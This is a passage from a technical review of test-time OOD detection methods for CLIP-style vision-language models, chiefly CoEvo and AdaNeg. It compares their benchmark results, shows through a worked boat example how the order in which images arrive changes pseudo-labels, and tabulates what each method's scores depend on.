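*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) also changes the text. Its method, CoEvo, adds the five dictionary words closest to an image it classifies as OOD, or the five furthest from an image it classifies as known. It stores up to ten images per name. When the store is full, a new image can replace only a stored image whose match was less certain.

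CoEvo calculates each score twice. The preliminary score, which determines what to store, weights the text at 0.8 and the stored images at 0.2. After the update, CoEvo reverses these weights to calculate the final score.

With ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset and the four usual OOD sets, average FPR95 was 25.40% for NegLabel, 18.92% for AdaNeg and 10.22% for CoEvo. In CoEvo's ablation, storing images helped more than adding words. Images alone reduced FPR95 from 24.97% to 17.41%, while words alone reduced it to 21.77%. CoEvo was slower than NegLabel, processing 408 images per second compared with 962.

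Near-OOD detection hardly benefited. On the OpenOOD benchmark, AUROC was 75.18% for NegLabel, 76.70% for AdaNeg and 75.37% for CoEvo. This would be expected if the pseudo-labels come from a detector that already performs poorly on near-OOD images.

### Wrong guesses, rare images and changes of order

A wrong pseudo-label can affect later images. Suppose "car" is a known class, "ship" is a negative label, and the detector receives two photographs of boats. Using the text alone, it scores a boat on a trailer 0.80 and a boat on water 0.10. The two images have a cosine similarity of 0.85, far higher than either has with any word. The table shows the results of CoEvo's formulas with cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.75, ignoring the extra words.

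| Order of arrival | Final score, boat on trailer | Final score, boat on water |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer first | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Water first | 0.16 | 0.02 |

With the same images, names and model, the result depends on which photograph arrives first. If the trailer photograph arrives first, the detector stores it under "car". The boat on water then resembles that stored photograph much more than it resembles the word "ship", so the detector accepts both boats. If the boat on water arrives first, the detector stores it under "ship" and rejects both.

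CoEvo calculates the final score after storing the image, so it compares the image partly with itself. The image's cosine with itself is 1, which pushes the final score towards the preliminary decision. Leaving doubtful images out of the store protects against uncertain guesses, but not against confident wrong ones. The paper lists very noisy or adversarial streams as a limitation. Its experiments vary the number and mix of test images but not their order.

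The mix matters when one group is rare. The next table gives FPR95 in per cent for ImageNet as known and SUN as OOD.

| Known images | OOD images | NegLabel | AdaNeg | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 23.00 | 28.00 | 17.00 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20.50 | 14.00 | 6.70 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 21.55 | 8.01 | 5.27 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 25.92 | 10.08 | 5.76 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 19.69 | 17.40 | 14.77 |

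With only 100 OOD images, AdaNeg's advantage over the fixed detector shrinks from almost 14 points to about 2, because it has few OOD examples to store. With only 100 known images, AdaNeg does worse than the fixed detector. The evidence for both results is thin, however. The results with 100 known images are all whole numbers, which suggests that FPR95 here is the percentage of known images rejected rather than of OOD images accepted. If so, AdaNeg rejects five more known images than the fixed detector.

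A stream without OOD images may be even harder for CoEvo. CoEvo sets its threshold by splitting recent scores into two groups, so it can put images of known classes in the lower group and store them under negative labels.

Changing the model's weights during use can do more damage than storing images. Tent, an earlier method, adjusts some of the weights to make the model's predictions more confident. This makes sense if every image belongs to a known class, but it also raises confidence on OOD images. When Zhu and colleagues ran Tent on ImageNet photographs mixed with iNaturalist images, the model rejected 35.74% of the OOD images, compared with 86.53% for unadapted CLIP. The harm was much smaller with the other three OOD sets, and Tent slightly improved the overall result on ImageNet-R, which contains images in other styles.

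Adaptation still depends on pretraining, because CLIP supplies the first pseudo-labels and all the embeddings. In a medical test, Zhu and colleagues' method raised the harmonic mean of known-class accuracy and OOD rejection from CLIP's 33.45% to 45.96%, still well below the 76.79% it averaged on ImageNet.

### What each method depends on

The table lists what can change an image's score when the class names and settings stay fixed. If the threshold were set on source images, any row would also depend on the source.

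| Method | Source images | Other target images | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, NegLabel | None | None | Both encoders and the match between them |
| CoOp | Through four shared prompt vectors | None | Both encoders and the match between them |
| TipAdaptor | Through stored examples | None | Both encoders and the match between them |
| Linear probe | Through all the class weights | None | Image encoder |
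| Mahalanobis distance | Through class averages and covariance | None | Image encoder |
| Full fine-tuning | Through all the weights | None | Starting weights |
| COOkeD | Through two of three classifiers | None | Both encoders, and the match between them for one classifier |
| CoLOR | Through training | Through training | Starting weights, if the encoder is pretrained |
| AdaNeg, CoEvo | None | Through earlier images and their order | Both encoders and the match between them |
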